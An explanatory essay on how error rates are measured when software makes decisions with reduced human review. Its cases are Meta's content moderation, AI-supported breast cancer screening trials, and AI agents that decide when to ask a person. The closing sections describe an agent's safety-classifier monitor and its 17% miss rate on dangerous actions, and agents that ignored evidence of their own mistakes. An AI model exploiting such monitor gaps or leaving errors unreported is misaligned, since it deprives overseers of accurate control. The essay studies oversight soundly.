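Klerman and Lee's *The Selection of Disputes at Forty* shows why close cases are the ones that meet this condition. Suppose the plaintiff believes the case lies exactly on the legal standard, giving a 50% chance of winning, and the defendant's estimate is one standard deviation lower, giving a 16% chance. They differ by 34 points and go to trial. If both estimates move two standard deviations in the defendant's favour, the parties still disagree as much about the facts, but the plaintiff now estimates a 2.2% chance of winning and the defendant estimates 0.1%, so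 they settle.

Priest and Klein's best-known prediction follows from this. As the parties get better at predicting outcomes, only cases very close to the standard reach trial, and plaintiffs win about half of them if both sides have equal stakes. This would be true whether plaintiffs deserved to win 10% or 90% of all disputes.

The prediction has had only modest empirical support, according to Klerman and Lee, but the point about selection has held up well. In one study they describe, 10% of the malpractice claims in which experts found a doctor's error went to trial, compared with 23% of the others, so trial verdicts would understate how often patients had good claims. Another study looked at thirteenth-century private prosecutions, in which judges began taking jury verdicts even when the parties had settled. Juries found 82% of defendants guilty in the contested cases and 37% in the settled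 ones. The bias ran in opposite directions in the two studies, so its direction also has to be measured.

YouTube's 50% appeal success rate does not confirm the theory, because uploaders can't settle with YouTube, appealing takes little effort, and a removed video usually matters much more to its creator than to the company. As in the theory, though, people choose which decisions to contest. If YouTube made appealing easier, more people with weak cases would appeal and the success rate would drop, even if removals were no more accurate than before.

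Lee and Klerman (2016), in *The Priest-Klein hypotheses*, cite their earlier proof that win rates carry some information about the law or the judges under a plausible set of assumptions. Priest and Klein's claim that nothing could be inferred from win rates was therefore too strong. A jump from 25% to 50% within three months, just after a company has announced that it will rely more on software, is also informative, even though it can't be converted into an error rate.

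Selection is even stronger when a case has to pass through several stages. Appeals Centre Europe, an independent body that hears disputes between users and platforms, ruled against Facebook, Instagram, TikTok and YouTube in more than three quarters of its decisions between November 2024 and August 2025 (MLex, *Most content-moderation decisions were overturned by EU appeals body, report finds*, 2025). That share overstates how often platforms are wrong overall, because the cases come from users who cared enough to take a dispute outside the platform. Some rulings were also defaults, in which the centre found for the user because the platform failed to send the disputed content (Tech Buzz Ireland, *Appeals Centre Europe's First Transparency Report Shines Light on Social Media Mistakes*).

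### Meta raises the bar for removal

In January 2025, Meta announced that it would focus its own searches on illegal content and severe violations and rely more on users' reports for milder ones. According to Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025), the company also audited its automated systems and switched off those that made too many mistakes. It gave other classifiers more signals, raised the confidence that software needed before removing a post, and required several layers of review for some removals.

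Meta reported that its mistakes in the United States halved between the last quarter of 2024 and the end of the first quarter of 2025. By the second quarter, weekly mistakes were down more than 75%, according to Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025).

A higher threshold can produce a drop of that size with the same software. Suppose a classifier flags 1,000 posts. It is most confident about 600 of them, and 96% of those break the rules. Of the next 300, 80% do, and of the last 100, half do. (The numbers are invented.)

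| Posts removed | Mistaken removals | Precision | Violating posts left up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 600 | 24 | 96% | 290 |
| Top 900 | 84 | 90.7% | 50 |
| All 1,000 | 134 | 86.6% | 0 |

Precision is the share of removals that were correct. Moving from the bottom row of the table to the top cuts mistaken removals by 82% and raises precision by more than nine points, but leaves 290 more violating posts online. YouTube moved down the table in 2020 by lowering its removal threshold, and Meta moved up it in 2025 by raising its own.

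Social Media Today made the same objection when Meta announced the 75% drop, arguing that a company will inevitably make fewer mistakes if it enforces its rules less. But Meta also switched off its worst systems and gave others better signals, and those steps can remove mistakes while missing fewer violations than a general cut in enforcement would. The company does not separate the effect of each step.

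### Fewer mistakes and better precision

The number of mistakes depends on two things:

mistakes = removals × (1 − precision)

In December 2025, Meta began to publish precision, the share of its enforcement actions that were correct. Appeals reveal only the errors that someone contests, but Meta's *Precision* (2025) describes sampling from the posts the company acted on, whether or not anyone complained. People label each sampled post as violating or not, and two people may label the same post, with a third to break ties. The measure covers most enforcement actions but not all, and Meta warns that labellers make mistakes too.

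Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) puts precision, the share of removals that were correct, at more than 90% on Facebook and more than 87% on Instagram for that quarter. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) gives averages of about 91% for Facebook and 92% for Instagram by the end of June 2026. Facebook's precision therefore barely changed, while the share of Instagram removals that were mistaken fell from as much as 13% to about 8%. In the last quarter of 2025, a bug more than doubled the number of false positives for what Meta calls a very brief period.

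None of these figures predates the January 2025 change. The closest baseline is Meta's estimate that one to two of every ten removals in December 2024 may have been mistakes, excluding its actions against large spam attacks. That implies precision of 80% to 90%. If precision was 80%, the share of mistaken removals had halved by late 2025, but if it was 90%, Facebook had made little or no progress and Instagram may have become worse.

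PPC Land's *1,000 Meta staff process 61.4m content actions under EU's Digital Services Act* reports a 2024 "automation overturn rate" of 7.47% in the European Union for both Facebook and Instagram. It also reports that about a quarter of more than 3.5 million appeals against removals on Facebook succeeded. Reversals include only mistakes that someone noticed and corrected, so an overturn rate of 7.47% is compatible with 10% or 20% of removals being wrong.

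Judging by this rough baseline, better precision alone is unlikely to explain a 75% fall in mistakes. For mistakes to fall that far with removals constant, precision in the United States would have had to rise from 80% to 95%, which is higher than any worldwide figure Meta has published. If precision rose from 80% to 90%, Meta would also have had to halve removals. If precision was 90% throughout, removals would have had to fall by three quarters. This is only a plausibility check, because American precision may differ from the worldwide average.

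Meta's removals fell in the first quarter of 2025. Engadget's *Facebook sees rise in violent content and harassment after policy changes* reports that Meta removed 3.4 million pieces of hateful content, the fewest since 2018. Spam removals dropped from 730 million to 366 million, and removals of fake accounts from 1.4 billion to 1 billion. The higher thresholds are only one possible cause. Spammers may have posted less, and Meta attributes a drop in removals of organised hate on Facebook to a bug. Meta also reported fewer appeals and fewer restored posts, which would be expected with fewer removals to contest.

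A precision of 90% can still leave tens of millions of mistaken removals in a quarter. *Meta touts reduction in policy enforcement mistakes* (Nightingale) reports that Meta counted more than 36.5 million false positives on Facebook and 16.2 million on Instagram in the third quarter of 2025, or over 570,000 a day in total. Dividing these counts by the share of each platform's removals that were mistaken suggests that Meta removed at least 365 million items on Facebook and 125 million on Instagram.

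Meta presented the same mistakes in a more flattering way, as fewer than one in every 1,000 pieces of content that users produced. That rate is a share of the hundreds of billions of posts on the two platforms, nearly all of which nobody would consider removing, so a company could lower it by attracting more harmless posts. Someone whose post has been removed will care more about the error rate among removals, which was one in ten.

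Meta also changed its rules in January 2025. SMEX (2025), a digital-rights organisation, argues that figures from before and after are not comparable, because the new rules alter what counts as a violation. A post that Meta would have correctly removed in 2024 may now be permitted, in which case it does not count as a missed violation, however many people see it.

### Violent content on Facebook

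Meta measures the violations it misses by their prevalence, the estimated share of views that go to posts that break its rules. The estimate is based on a sample that reviewers label. YouTube's Violative View Rate is a similar measure. If higher thresholds let more violations through, prevalence should rise.

Each quarter, Meta has said that prevalence stayed broadly the same in most areas, with a few exceptions. Violent and graphic content on Facebook has repeatedly been one of them. The figures below for that content come from four of Meta's reports, including *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026).

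| Quarter | Share of views | Meta's explanation for the change |
|---|---|---|
| Q4 2024 | 0.06–0.07% | |
| Q1 2025 | About 0.09% | More sharing of such content, and work to reduce mistakes |
| Q3 2025 | 0.19–0.20% | Largely changes in reviewers' training and workflow |
| Q4 2025 | 0.15–0.16% | Adjusted detection technology |
| Q2 2026 | 0.20–0.21% | Real-world events |

The measured share roughly tripled in a year and a half. Meta gave no number in its summary for the second quarter of 2025, but it said that prevalence had increased "as a result of changes we made to reduce mistakes". Meta thereby acknowledged that the higher removal threshold let more violent content through, and said it had since acted to limit the increase.

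It is unclear how much of the tripling the thresholds caused. After Meta retrained the people who label the samples, they classified more posts as violations, which raised measured prevalence even if users saw the same content. Wars and attacks also put more violent footage online. Still, each report compares a quarter with the one before it, so a reader who followed only those comparisons could easily miss the size of the change since 2024.

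Prevalence changed less for other kinds of content. Bullying and harassment on Facebook rose from 0.06–0.07% to 0.07–0.08% in the first quarter of 2025, which Meta attributed to a spike in March. Social Media Today noted that Meta was acting on far fewer such posts and finding a smaller share of them before users reported them. The small rise in prevalence is consistent with the drop in enforcement if most of the posts that Meta stopped removing had few views, or if the new rules allow them.

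Retraining may also have affected precision. If the people who label removed posts had the same training, and it taught them to recognise more violations, they would judge more removals correct, and precision would rise along with prevalence. Meta published its first precision figures for the quarter in which it changed the training, and on Instagram the changes were still raising the measured prevalence of nudity a quarter later. Some of Instagram's five-point gain could therefore come from the labelling, though Meta does not say whether the same people label the removed posts and the posts used to measure prevalence.

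### Language models take over the queue

By early 2025, Meta was using language models to take posts out of reviewers' queues when the models were highly confident that the posts broke no rule. Reviewers then agree with more of the flags they see, and their statistics leave out any violations that the models cleared by mistake. The same happens when a bank lets a model close its least suspicious alerts.

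*Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI* (Hutchinson, 2026), citing the Financial Times, reports that AI handled 50% of Meta's review tasks in June 2026 and that Meta wanted to reach 90% by the end of the year. heise online's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* (2026), drawing on the same article, applies the 90% target only to certain types of content. Despite Hutchinson's headline, neither version means that 90% of reviewers will lose their jobs. The 50% of tasks handled by AI could also be much less than half of the work if those tasks are the quick decisions.

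If one model flags a post and another model checks it, the decision is still unreviewed because no person has looked at the post, even if the check is called "review". If the second model rejects the flag, that reversal is not an override either. A company that kept counting such reversals as overrides could report a steady override rate while removing people from the process.

The models also depend on the people they replace. Meta first used Google's Gemini and then switched to its own model, trained on human moderators' decisions, according to RedUSERS's *Meta quiere moderar el 90% del contenido de sus redes con IA* (2026). Such a model can reproduce the moderators' habits, including their mistakes. Slang and rules keep changing, but each year there will be fewer new human decisions to train on. YouTube gave the need for such decisions as a reason for keeping human review in 2020, along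 with the need to check the software.

A model that misreads a phrase will repeat the error wherever the phrase appears, unlike a tired reviewer, whose mistakes are scattered. *Meta Replaces Human Content Moderators with AI, Raising Rights Concerns* (2026), an entry in an OECD database, records that the Oversight Board, which reviews some of Meta's moderation decisions, has raised concerns about systematic errors that affect millions of decisions. In June the database classed the switch to AI as a hazard because nobody had yet documented harm from it.

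Complaints from inside Meta followed in November. *Meta Insiders Concerned Over A.I. Content Moderation Push* (Heer, 2026) quotes the Guardian's report that moderation now runs on "skeleton teams", some of which have lost half or two thirds of their staff. Employees said the AI handles nuance poorly, especially outside English, and takes down posts that should stay up. *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) quotes an employee who said it had become much harder to reach anyone able to fix a mistake. If that is right, successful appeals could fall just because fewer people get through.

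These reports come from unnamed employees and include no error rates. The only count in the coverage is from the monitoring group Repro Uncensored, which recorded 210 account takedowns on Meta's platforms in 2025 and 657 in the first half of 2026, about six times as many per month, according to *Meta insiders warn AI moderation push risks sweeping political consequences* (2026). But the group can record only the takedowns it learns of, so its numbers have the same weakness as appeals and would grow if more people heard about the group. They also cover accounts, whereas Meta's precision figures cover content.

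Meta replied that its newer systems make 13% fewer mistakes than people on average and find 10% more violations. The size of the improvement is hard to judge without the underlying rates. Suppose reviewers remove 100 posts, 90 of them correctly. If "mistakes" means wrongful removals, the AI would remove 99 posts correctly and 8.7 wrongly, which raises precision from 90% to about 92%. This improvement is modest, and much smaller than an earlier result. daily.dev's *Meta rolls out new AI content enforcement systems* reports that when Meta introduced the systems in March, its early tests showed error rates falling by more than 60%.

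Meta and its employees could also both be right. If the AI made 30% fewer mistakes than people on four fifths of posts and 55% more on the other fifth, it would make 13% fewer overall, assuming that people err equally often on both groups. Speakers of a language in that last fifth would see moderation get much worse. Precision figures for each language would settle the question, but Meta has published precision only as a worldwide average for each platform.

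### AI that measures what AI missed

In March 2026, Meta said it was also using AI to help measure prevalence, and that its next reports would reflect this. Until then the measure had been fairly independent of the software, because people decided whether the sampled posts broke the rules.

Suppose that 2,000 views in a sample of a million go to violating posts. Prevalence is then 0.2%, about the level of violent content on Facebook. Suppose also that all of those posts are online because the enforcement model classified them as acceptable. If the same model labels the sample with the same instructions and cut-off, it will classify them as acceptable again, and measured prevalence will be zero. With human labellers who recognise 90% of the violations, measured prevalence would be 0.18%. With a different model that repeats half of the first model's mistakes and makes no others, it would be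 0.1%. Replacing the human labellers with that second model would therefore make prevalence appear to fall by almost half, although users would be seeing the same posts.

Measurement will not be as bad in practice as in the extreme case. Meta removes a post only when its software rates a violation as highly likely, so a model that labels samples at a lower cut-off can still find violations that Meta left up. The company also says AI will "help", which suggests people will still do some of the labelling, though it has not said how much.

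In the report for the first half of 2026, the prevalence of nudity on Facebook fell from 0.10–0.11% to 0.07–0.08%, and Meta credited language models with closing gaps in enforcement. The fall is good evidence that the models work if people labelled the samples used to measure prevalence. If a related model labelled them, some of the fall could be nudity that neither model recognised. The new method must have detected some violations, since measured violent content rose on both platforms in the same period.

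Precision has the same weakness, because a model that grades its own removals will tend to rate them as correct, pushing measured precision towards 100%. In December 2025, Meta described people labelling those samples, and its March announcement mentions only prevalence. If that division lasts, people will still check the posts that software removes, while software does more of the checking of posts it leaves up.

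There are decent arguments for using AI to label the samples. Human labeling standards can shift, as the effects of retraining showed, while software can apply one interpretation from quarter to quarter and label far larger samples. It also spares people from watching disturbing material all day. These advantages make the measure more consistent and humane, but not more independent. Meta could protect its independence by having people label a random part of each sample without seeing the model's answer, and by publishing both sets of results. It would need to start in the first quarter it uses the new method, because otherwise nobody could tell whether a change in the results came from what users saw or from the new labeling method.

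## Breast cancer screening: AI triage tested against later diagnoses

Meta's figures for precision and prevalence depend on the accuracy of the labels on the sampled posts. Breast cancer screening can be checked more independently, against later diagnoses. If a radiologist clears the mammogram (a breast X-ray) of a woman with a growing tumour, a doctor will probably diagnose the tumour within a few years, even if the software also missed it. Most organisations never learn such outcomes and have to re-examine samples of their decisions instead.

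In many European programmes, two radiologists read each mammogram independently. If either suspects cancer, the case usually goes to a consensus meeting, where radiologists decide whether to recall the woman for further tests. An interval cancer is one that doctors diagnose after a clear mammogram and before the next screening.

### MASAI: one radiologist or two

In Sweden's MASAI trial, an AI risk score determined whether one or two radiologists read a mammogram. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reports that the trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported screening or standard double reading between April 2021 and December 2022. Transpara software scored mammograms in the AI group from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those scoring 1 to 9, and two read those scoring 10. The few that the software failed to score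 went to standard double reading.

In MASAI, a human still read every mammogram. The trial tested reduced human review, so its results are not evidence that software can safely clear mammograms alone.

The software also marked suspicious areas on mammograms that scored 8 or more. Radiologists were supposed to display these marks only after reading the image unaided, but they could see the risk score from the start. Hernström and colleagues wanted the score to make radiologists slower to recall women with low scores and more alert to cancer in women with high ones. This deliberately uses the effect that Epping and colleagues analysed in images of blood cells.

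| | AI-supported screening | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Women recalled | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| False alarms | 772 | 765 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |

Radiologists did 44% fewer readings and found 29% more cancers, with almost the same number of false alarms. The interval cancer counts come from Lund University, which ran the trial.

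*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final result. The researchers decided in advance to treat AI-supported screening as no worse than double reading if they could rule out an interval cancer rate more than 20% higher. The observed rate was 12% lower (1.55 per 1,000 women compared with 1.76), with a 95% confidence interval from 35% lower to 18% higher. AI-supported screening narrowly met this criterion, but the trial did not establish that it reduces interval cancers.

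This result would have been hard to predict from the radiologists' override rate. The software put a special flag on the riskiest 1.2% of mammograms, and the radiologists had instructions to recall those women unless the finding was an obvious false alarm. They recalled only 38.9% of them. The 61% override rate alone doesn't show that the software or the radiologists performed badly. Screening found just 338 cancers in the whole AI group, so even if all of them had been among the 655 flagged mammograms, almost half of the flags would have been false alarms.

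The trial also can't separate the effect of the routing from the effect of the marks. If moving from two readers to one caused radiologists to miss 20 cancers, while the scores and marks helped them find another 96, the result would be the same 76 extra cancers. A hospital that copied the single reading but not the marks could find fewer cancers than before. Despite the higher total, AI-supported screening may also be worse at finding particular types of tumour. Radiologists in the AI group found 31 invasive lobular cancers, which can be hard to see on a mammogram, compared with 40 in the other group, though chance could explain that difference.

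### PRAIM: a "normal" tag and a safety net

Two radiologists still read every mammogram in Germany's PRAIM study. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) covers 461,818 women screened at 12 sites between July 2021 and February 2023. At least one of the two radiologists used AI-supported viewing software for 260,739 of the women, and the rest formed the control group.

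The software, made by the German company Vara, used two thresholds. It tagged mammograms below the lower one, 59% of the AI group, as "normal" in the radiologist's worklist. A "safety net" applied to mammograms above the upper one. If the radiologist judged one of these unsuspicious, the software showed an alert with the suspicious area marked, which the radiologist could accept or reject. The software gave no advice on mammograms between the thresholds.

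| Safety net in the AI group | Mammograms |
|---|---|
| Scored above the upper threshold | 3,959 |
| Radiologist saw the prompt | 2,233 |
| Radiologist accepted the prompt | 1,077 |
| Accepted prompt led to a recall | 541 |
| Accepted prompt led to a cancer diagnosis | 204 |

The override rate depends on how it is calculated. Radiologists rejected 1,156 prompts, which is 52% of the prompts they saw and 29% of the mammograms the software rated highly suspicious. The second rate is lower because the software showed no prompt when the radiologist already agreed with it. If accepted prompts that did not lead to a recall also count as overrides, the rate is 76% of prompts shown.

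Eisemann and colleagues write that radiologists would otherwise have missed the 204 cancers. That may be slightly too strong, since the second radiologist might have spotted some of them without a prompt. But 204 cancers is about 0.8 per 1,000 women, close to the study's estimated difference of 1.0 per 1,000 between AI-supported and standard reading, so standard reading would probably have missed most of them.

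The 1,156 rejected prompts are harder to judge because some rejections spared healthy women a recall, while others may have left a cancer undiagnosed. Eisemann and colleagues planned to follow the women for two to three years to find out.

Radiologists also disagreed with the "normal" tag. They recalled 1,905 women whose mammograms carried it and found 20 cancers, or one for every 95 recalls. Recalls after accepted prompts also began with a disagreement between a radiologist and the software, but they found one cancer for every 2.7 recalls and so were far more useful to patients.

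Comparing the AI group with the control group gives a rough check on whether the "normal" tag made radiologists less careful. The software also scored the control group's mammograms, and radiologists reading without the AI viewer found 25 cancers among the 107,164 it rated normal. That is 23 per 100,000, compared with 13 per 100,000 in the AI group. Radiologists using the AI viewer spent a median of 16 seconds on a mammogram tagged normal and 30 seconds on one with no advice, so they may have read the tagged ones too quickly. But the cancer counts are small, the rates are not adjusted for differences between the groups, and chance could explain much of the gap. Interval cancers among women with a "normal" tag would be much better evidence.

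### Why PRAIM's comparison needed correcting

Radiologists in PRAIM chose the viewer for each mammogram, so women were not assigned to groups at random. The radiologists could see the "normal" tag before choosing. Some read the tagged mammograms in the AI viewer and switched to other software for the rest, partly because the AI viewer at first lacked a tool for enlarging all four images at once. The control group therefore received a larger share of difficult cases.

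Eisemann and colleagues corrected for this by estimating the chance that each mammogram would end up in the AI group, given which radiologists read it and whether it had a "normal" tag. They then gave most weight to mammograms that could easily have gone either way. The correction made a large difference:

| Per 1,000 women | AI group | Control group |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found, before correction | 6.4 | 6.0 |
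| Cancers found, after correction | 6.7 | 5.7 |
| Recalls, before correction | 44.5 | 38.4 |
| Recalls, after correction | 37.4 | 38.3 |

The corrected figures show a 17.6% higher detection rate with slightly fewer recalls, whereas the uncorrected ones show a smaller gain in detection and many more recalls. Adjusting for age, breast density and other factors changed little. The researchers also tested the method on a made-up intervention that should have had no effect, and found a difference of only 0.8%. That figure was uncertain by about ten percentage points either way, so the test can't rule out a moderate bias.

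The method can correct only for differences that the researchers recorded. If a radiologist opened an untagged mammogram, thought it looked difficult and switched viewers for that reason, the data would not show it. MASAI avoids this problem because it assigned women at random. PRAIM is the better guide to ordinary use because it covered far more radiologists, sites and types of machine, but it is weaker evidence that AI caused the improvement.

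### Mammograms that no radiologist reads

Eisemann and colleagues also calculated what would have happened if nobody had read the mammograms tagged normal. Detection would still have been 16.7% higher than in the control group, and recalls 15% lower. This calculation subtracts the cancers that radiologists found in mammograms tagged normal, but leaves out any that the radiologists also missed. It therefore shows only what full automation would lose compared with their actual reading, which was often quick.

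A Spanish trial tested automation more directly. Elías-Cabot, Romero-Martín and colleagues (2026), in *AI-based triage and decision support in mammography and digital tomosynthesis*, applied two reading strategies in parallel to the same 31,301 women. One was standard double reading. In the other, radiologists read only the mammograms that the AI did not class as low risk, about a third of the total. Because every woman had a standard double reading, the researchers could see what radiologists found in the mammograms that the automated strategy would have skipped.

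Allegretto reports in *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload* that the automated strategy found 15% more cancers but also recalled nearly 15% more women. Both increases came from ordinary digital mammography. Elías-Cabot and colleagues found that both rates stayed stable with tomosynthesis, which builds a three-dimensional image. The parallel design doesn't reveal cancers that both strategies missed, and finding those takes years of follow-up.

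Software may soon clear mammograms without a radiologist in routine practice. In September 2026, Vara announced European certification for autonomous triage in organised breast screening. It had said in June that more than half of Germany's programme used its AI. The certification does not show that any clinic has adopted autonomous triage. If German clinics stop reading mammograms tagged normal, radiologists will no longer find cancers like the 20 in PRAIM, and overrides on those mammograms will fall to zero. Interval cancers would then be the main evidence of what the software missed.

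### Slow cancers and the length of follow-up

A count of interval cancers leaves out missed cancers that take more than about two years to come to light. In MASAI, screening found 76 more cancers in the AI group than in the control group, but the AI group had only 11 fewer interval cancers, so it had 65 more diagnosed cancers in total. Random assignment should have given both groups similar numbers of women with cancer, so unless chance explains the gap, dozens of women in the control group probably still had undiagnosed tumours.

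This makes the trial's sensitivity figures less certain. Gommers and colleagues report that screening caught 80.5% of cancers in the AI group and 73.8% in the control group, counting only cancers that doctors had diagnosed by the end of follow-up. If the control group really had as many cancers as the AI group, double reading caught about 62% of them.

Some of those undiagnosed tumours will appear at a later screening. Others might never have caused harm, and finding them exposes women to unnecessary treatment. The AI group had 68 in situ cancers, which have not spread into surrounding tissue and may never do so, compared with 45 in the control group. PRAIM also found more in situ cancers with AI. None of the additional in situ cancers in MASAI were the lowest grade, which is reassuring, but the next screening round would be a stronger test. Radiologists should find fewer cancers in the AI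 group in that round if AI mainly brought diagnoses forward, but most of the gap between the groups would remain if many of the extra cancers were harmless.

Not all interval cancers result from screening mistakes. In *Missed and true interval cancers on digital breast tomosynthesis screening mammograms*, radiologists re-examined the earlier images of 46 interval cancers. They judged that 17% were clear misses, 41% had been invisible at screening, and the rest had shown faint signs.

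Invisible cancers make it easier to pass a test like MASAI's. If 41% of the control group's 93 interval cancers were invisible, about 55 were potentially detectable. A 20% rise in the total would add about 19 interval cancers, all potentially detectable, and so increase the number of that kind by 34%. A procedure could therefore miss many more visible cancers than double reading and still stay within the margin. The 46 cancers are a small sample from a different type of scan, so the size of this effect in MASAI is uncertain.

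Longer follow-up finds slower-growing tumours, but it also changes what counts as a miss. In a study of Google's mammography AI in the British health service, *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, the first radiologist to read each mammogram caught only 43.7% of cancers over 39 months. This is far below MASAI's figure, partly because it covers one reader instead of two, and probably also because the extra 15 months of follow-up added tumours that were tiny or absent at screening. A Norwegian study, *High risk score of breast cancer by artificial intelligence (AI)*, was even stricter for women with high AI scores, counting them as free of cancer only after two more clear screenings, which could take six years.

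A more sensitive scan can reveal missed cancers sooner. The ScreenTrustMRI trial offered MRI to women whose mammograms radiologists had cleared but whose AI risk score was high. Hall (2026), in *Can AI Risk Prediction Optimize the Use of Supplemental MRI*, reports that the rate of "early detection failure" was more than five times lower among women who had the MRI. The trial can't show how many cancers remain undetected among women with low scores. U.S. Bank's below-threshold tests had a similar limit.

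### When the threshold moves in routine use

A clinic may have changed its software by the time later diagnoses arrive. MASAI used version 1.7 of Transpara. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* compares that version with version 2.1 on Norwegian mammograms. The older version gave the top score of 10 to 87.1% of screen-detected cancers, and the newer one gave it to 93.5%. Both gave it to about 45% of interval cancers. A clinic that kept MASAI's rule of two readers for a score of 10 would therefore send a different set of mammograms to a second radiologist after the update. Google's researchers also had to recalibrate their threshold when they connected their AI to live British screening, because the incoming cases differed from those they had used to set it.

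When Copenhagen's screening programme introduced the AI system Transpara in November 2021, one radiologist read mammograms that scored up to 5 and two read the rest. In May 2022, the programme raised the limit for single reading to 7. Lauritzen, Lillholm and colleagues (2024), in *Early Indicators of the Impact of Using AI in Mammography Screening*, compared the periods before and after the AI was introduced. Radiologists' readings fell by a third, recalls fell from 3.09% to 2.46% of women, and the share of women with a cancer found at screening rose from 0.70% to 0.82%.

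The comparison makes the AI look somewhat better than it was. Slides by the programme's head, *Experience with introduction of AI in Breast Cancer Screening* (Vejborg, 2026), give a recall rate of 2.5% for the screening round before the comparison began, so the new rate was a return to normal. Women in the AI period had also waited longer since their previous screening (a median of 993 days, up from 845), which gave tumours more time to grow. The longer wait is unlikely to fully explain the rise in detection, since detection also rose among women who had waited about two and a half years in both periods.

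Vejborg's slides report a recall rate of 2.72% before the threshold change and 2.29% after it. Having fewer second readers would be expected to reduce recalls, but radiologists' growing experience with the software may also have contributed. The slides do not report cancer detection separately for the two periods, so the lower recall rate could reflect fewer false alarms, more missed cancers or both.

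Single readers recalled 215 (0.4%) of the 53,438 women whose mammograms the AI had scored as low risk, and 14 of those recalled had cancer. Despite the low override rate, at least some of the radiologists were therefore not rubber-stamping the AI's scores. All 14 women had a lesion that was new or had changed since their last mammogram. The radiologists could compare the two images, while the AI had only the latest one. Estimating how many similar cancers the radiologists missed requires data on interval cancers, which Vejborg still listed as the next step in February 2026, nearly four years after the threshold changed.

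## AI agents that decide when to ask a person

In the breast screening studies, software scored each mammogram and a rule written by people determined who read it. AI agents leave more of that choice to the software. An agent is an AI system that can use tools, for example to run code, edit files or send messages. It may take hundreds of steps on one task, more than anyone wants to approve one by one, so how much a person sees depends partly on when the agent stops to ask and how confident it claims to be.

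### How an agent's work reaches a person

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined 500,000 sessions of Claude Code, the company's coding agent. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than users interrupted it. It stopped most often to offer a choice between approaches (35% of stops), and only 11% of stops were to get approval before acting. Nobody sets a numerical threshold for these questions, so a new version of the model that asks more or less often could change the review share even if no one changes a setting.

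An agent that asks more often on hard tasks may still ask at the wrong moments. For *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) had a language model annotate 95 failed runs by teams of agents. In 72% of the runs, the record contained evidence against the error before the failure, and in 88% of those no agent acted on it. Because the sample included only failed runs, the figures don't measure how often agents catch their mistakes. But an agent that overlooks evidence of a mistake is unlikely to ask a person about it.

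A second model can also check the agent's actions. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a mode that lets the agent read files and edit its own project freely, while a separate classifier checks riskier actions, such as running shell commands. A fast filter flags anything doubtful, and a slower stage then reasons about the flagged actions. When an action is blocked, the agent first looks for a safer way to proceed. The user takes over only after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session.

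| | Harmless actions blocked | Dangerous actions missed |
|---|---|---|
| Fast filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% |

Suppose a company sent every blocked action to a person instead, and one action in 1,000 was dangerous. About 1% of the fast filter's flags would be correct, compared with 17% of the flags that survived both stages. Careful reviewers would therefore reject 99% of the flags from the fast filter alone and 83% of those that survived both stages, even though using both stages misses more dangerous actions.

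The 17% miss rate comes from only 52 real actions. An Anthropic employee had refused each one or someone had flagged it afterwards, so the test leaves out dangerous actions that nobody noticed.

Finally, the decision about whether a person should review the result can come after the agent has finished the task. READY, the testing method from Chatrath and colleagues that included the earlier formula for combined reliability, addresses this arrangement.

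### READY: accept the result or send it to a person

Chatrath and colleagues, most of them at Scale AI, tested 16 AI systems on 750 clinical audits. In one type of audit, the agent had to decide whether an intensive care patient developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. It searched the patient's records, applied the medical standard and answered yes, no, or one of two kinds of "indeterminate", along with its confidence as a percentage. If its confidence reached the threshold, the system accepted the answer. Otherwise, the case counted as sent to a clinician.

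The researchers split the cases at random into two halves of 375. On the first half, they looked for the threshold that sent the fewest cases to people while keeping estimated reliability at least five points above the target. They then applied that threshold unchanged to the second half. A system passed if the lower end of its 95% confidence range was at or above the target, which was 76% in the main comparison.

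| | Claude Sonnet 5 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct without review, first half | 72.5% | 72.8% |
| Correct without review, second half | 75.2% | 69.3% |
| Sent for review, second half | 29.6% | 39.2% |
| Correct among accepted answers, second half | 83.7% | 78.1% |
| Combined reliability, second half | 85.6% | 82.8% |

The second and fourth rows are calculated from the published results. For Sonnet 5, the calculation is 0.704 × 83.7% + 0.296 × 90% = 85.6%, where 90% is the assumed success rate of human review.

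Sonnet 5 needed less review because its confidence better predicted which of its answers were wrong. When one of its correct answers was paired at random with one of its wrong answers, the correct one had the higher confidence about 68% of the time, counting ties as half. The figure for GPT-5.4 was 60%, and chance would give 50%.

The two systems were almost equally accurate on the first half, which determined the thresholds, but Sonnet 5 was nearly six points more accurate on the second. Part of its lead in combined reliability therefore comes from higher accuracy, not better routing.

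Smaller review shares than 29.6% and 39.2% would also have worked. Sonnet 5 would still have passed the 76% test with only 12% of the second half sent to people, while GPT-5.4 would have failed at 12.5%. The researchers could not have known this in advance, and the five-point margin is meant to protect against a lucky first half. A company that used a smaller margin would get different review shares from the same agents.

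Stated confidence can also be too coarse to use. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave only five confidence values, and the procedure sent all of its cases to people. Confidence also isn't clearly the best signal, because a rule that always sent "indeterminate" answers to a person, and used confidence only for the rest, needed slightly less review on average across all systems and targets (48.9% of cases, compared with 53.0%).

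### The reviewers READY assumes

No clinician reviewed any of these cases. Chatrath and colleagues assumed that human review would produce the right answer 90% of the time, then repeated the analysis with other values.

| Assumed success of human review | Sonnet 5 cases sent | GPT-5.4 cases sent |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 41.6% | 68.8% |
| 90% | 29.6% | 39.2% |
| 100% | 25.6% | 27.2% |

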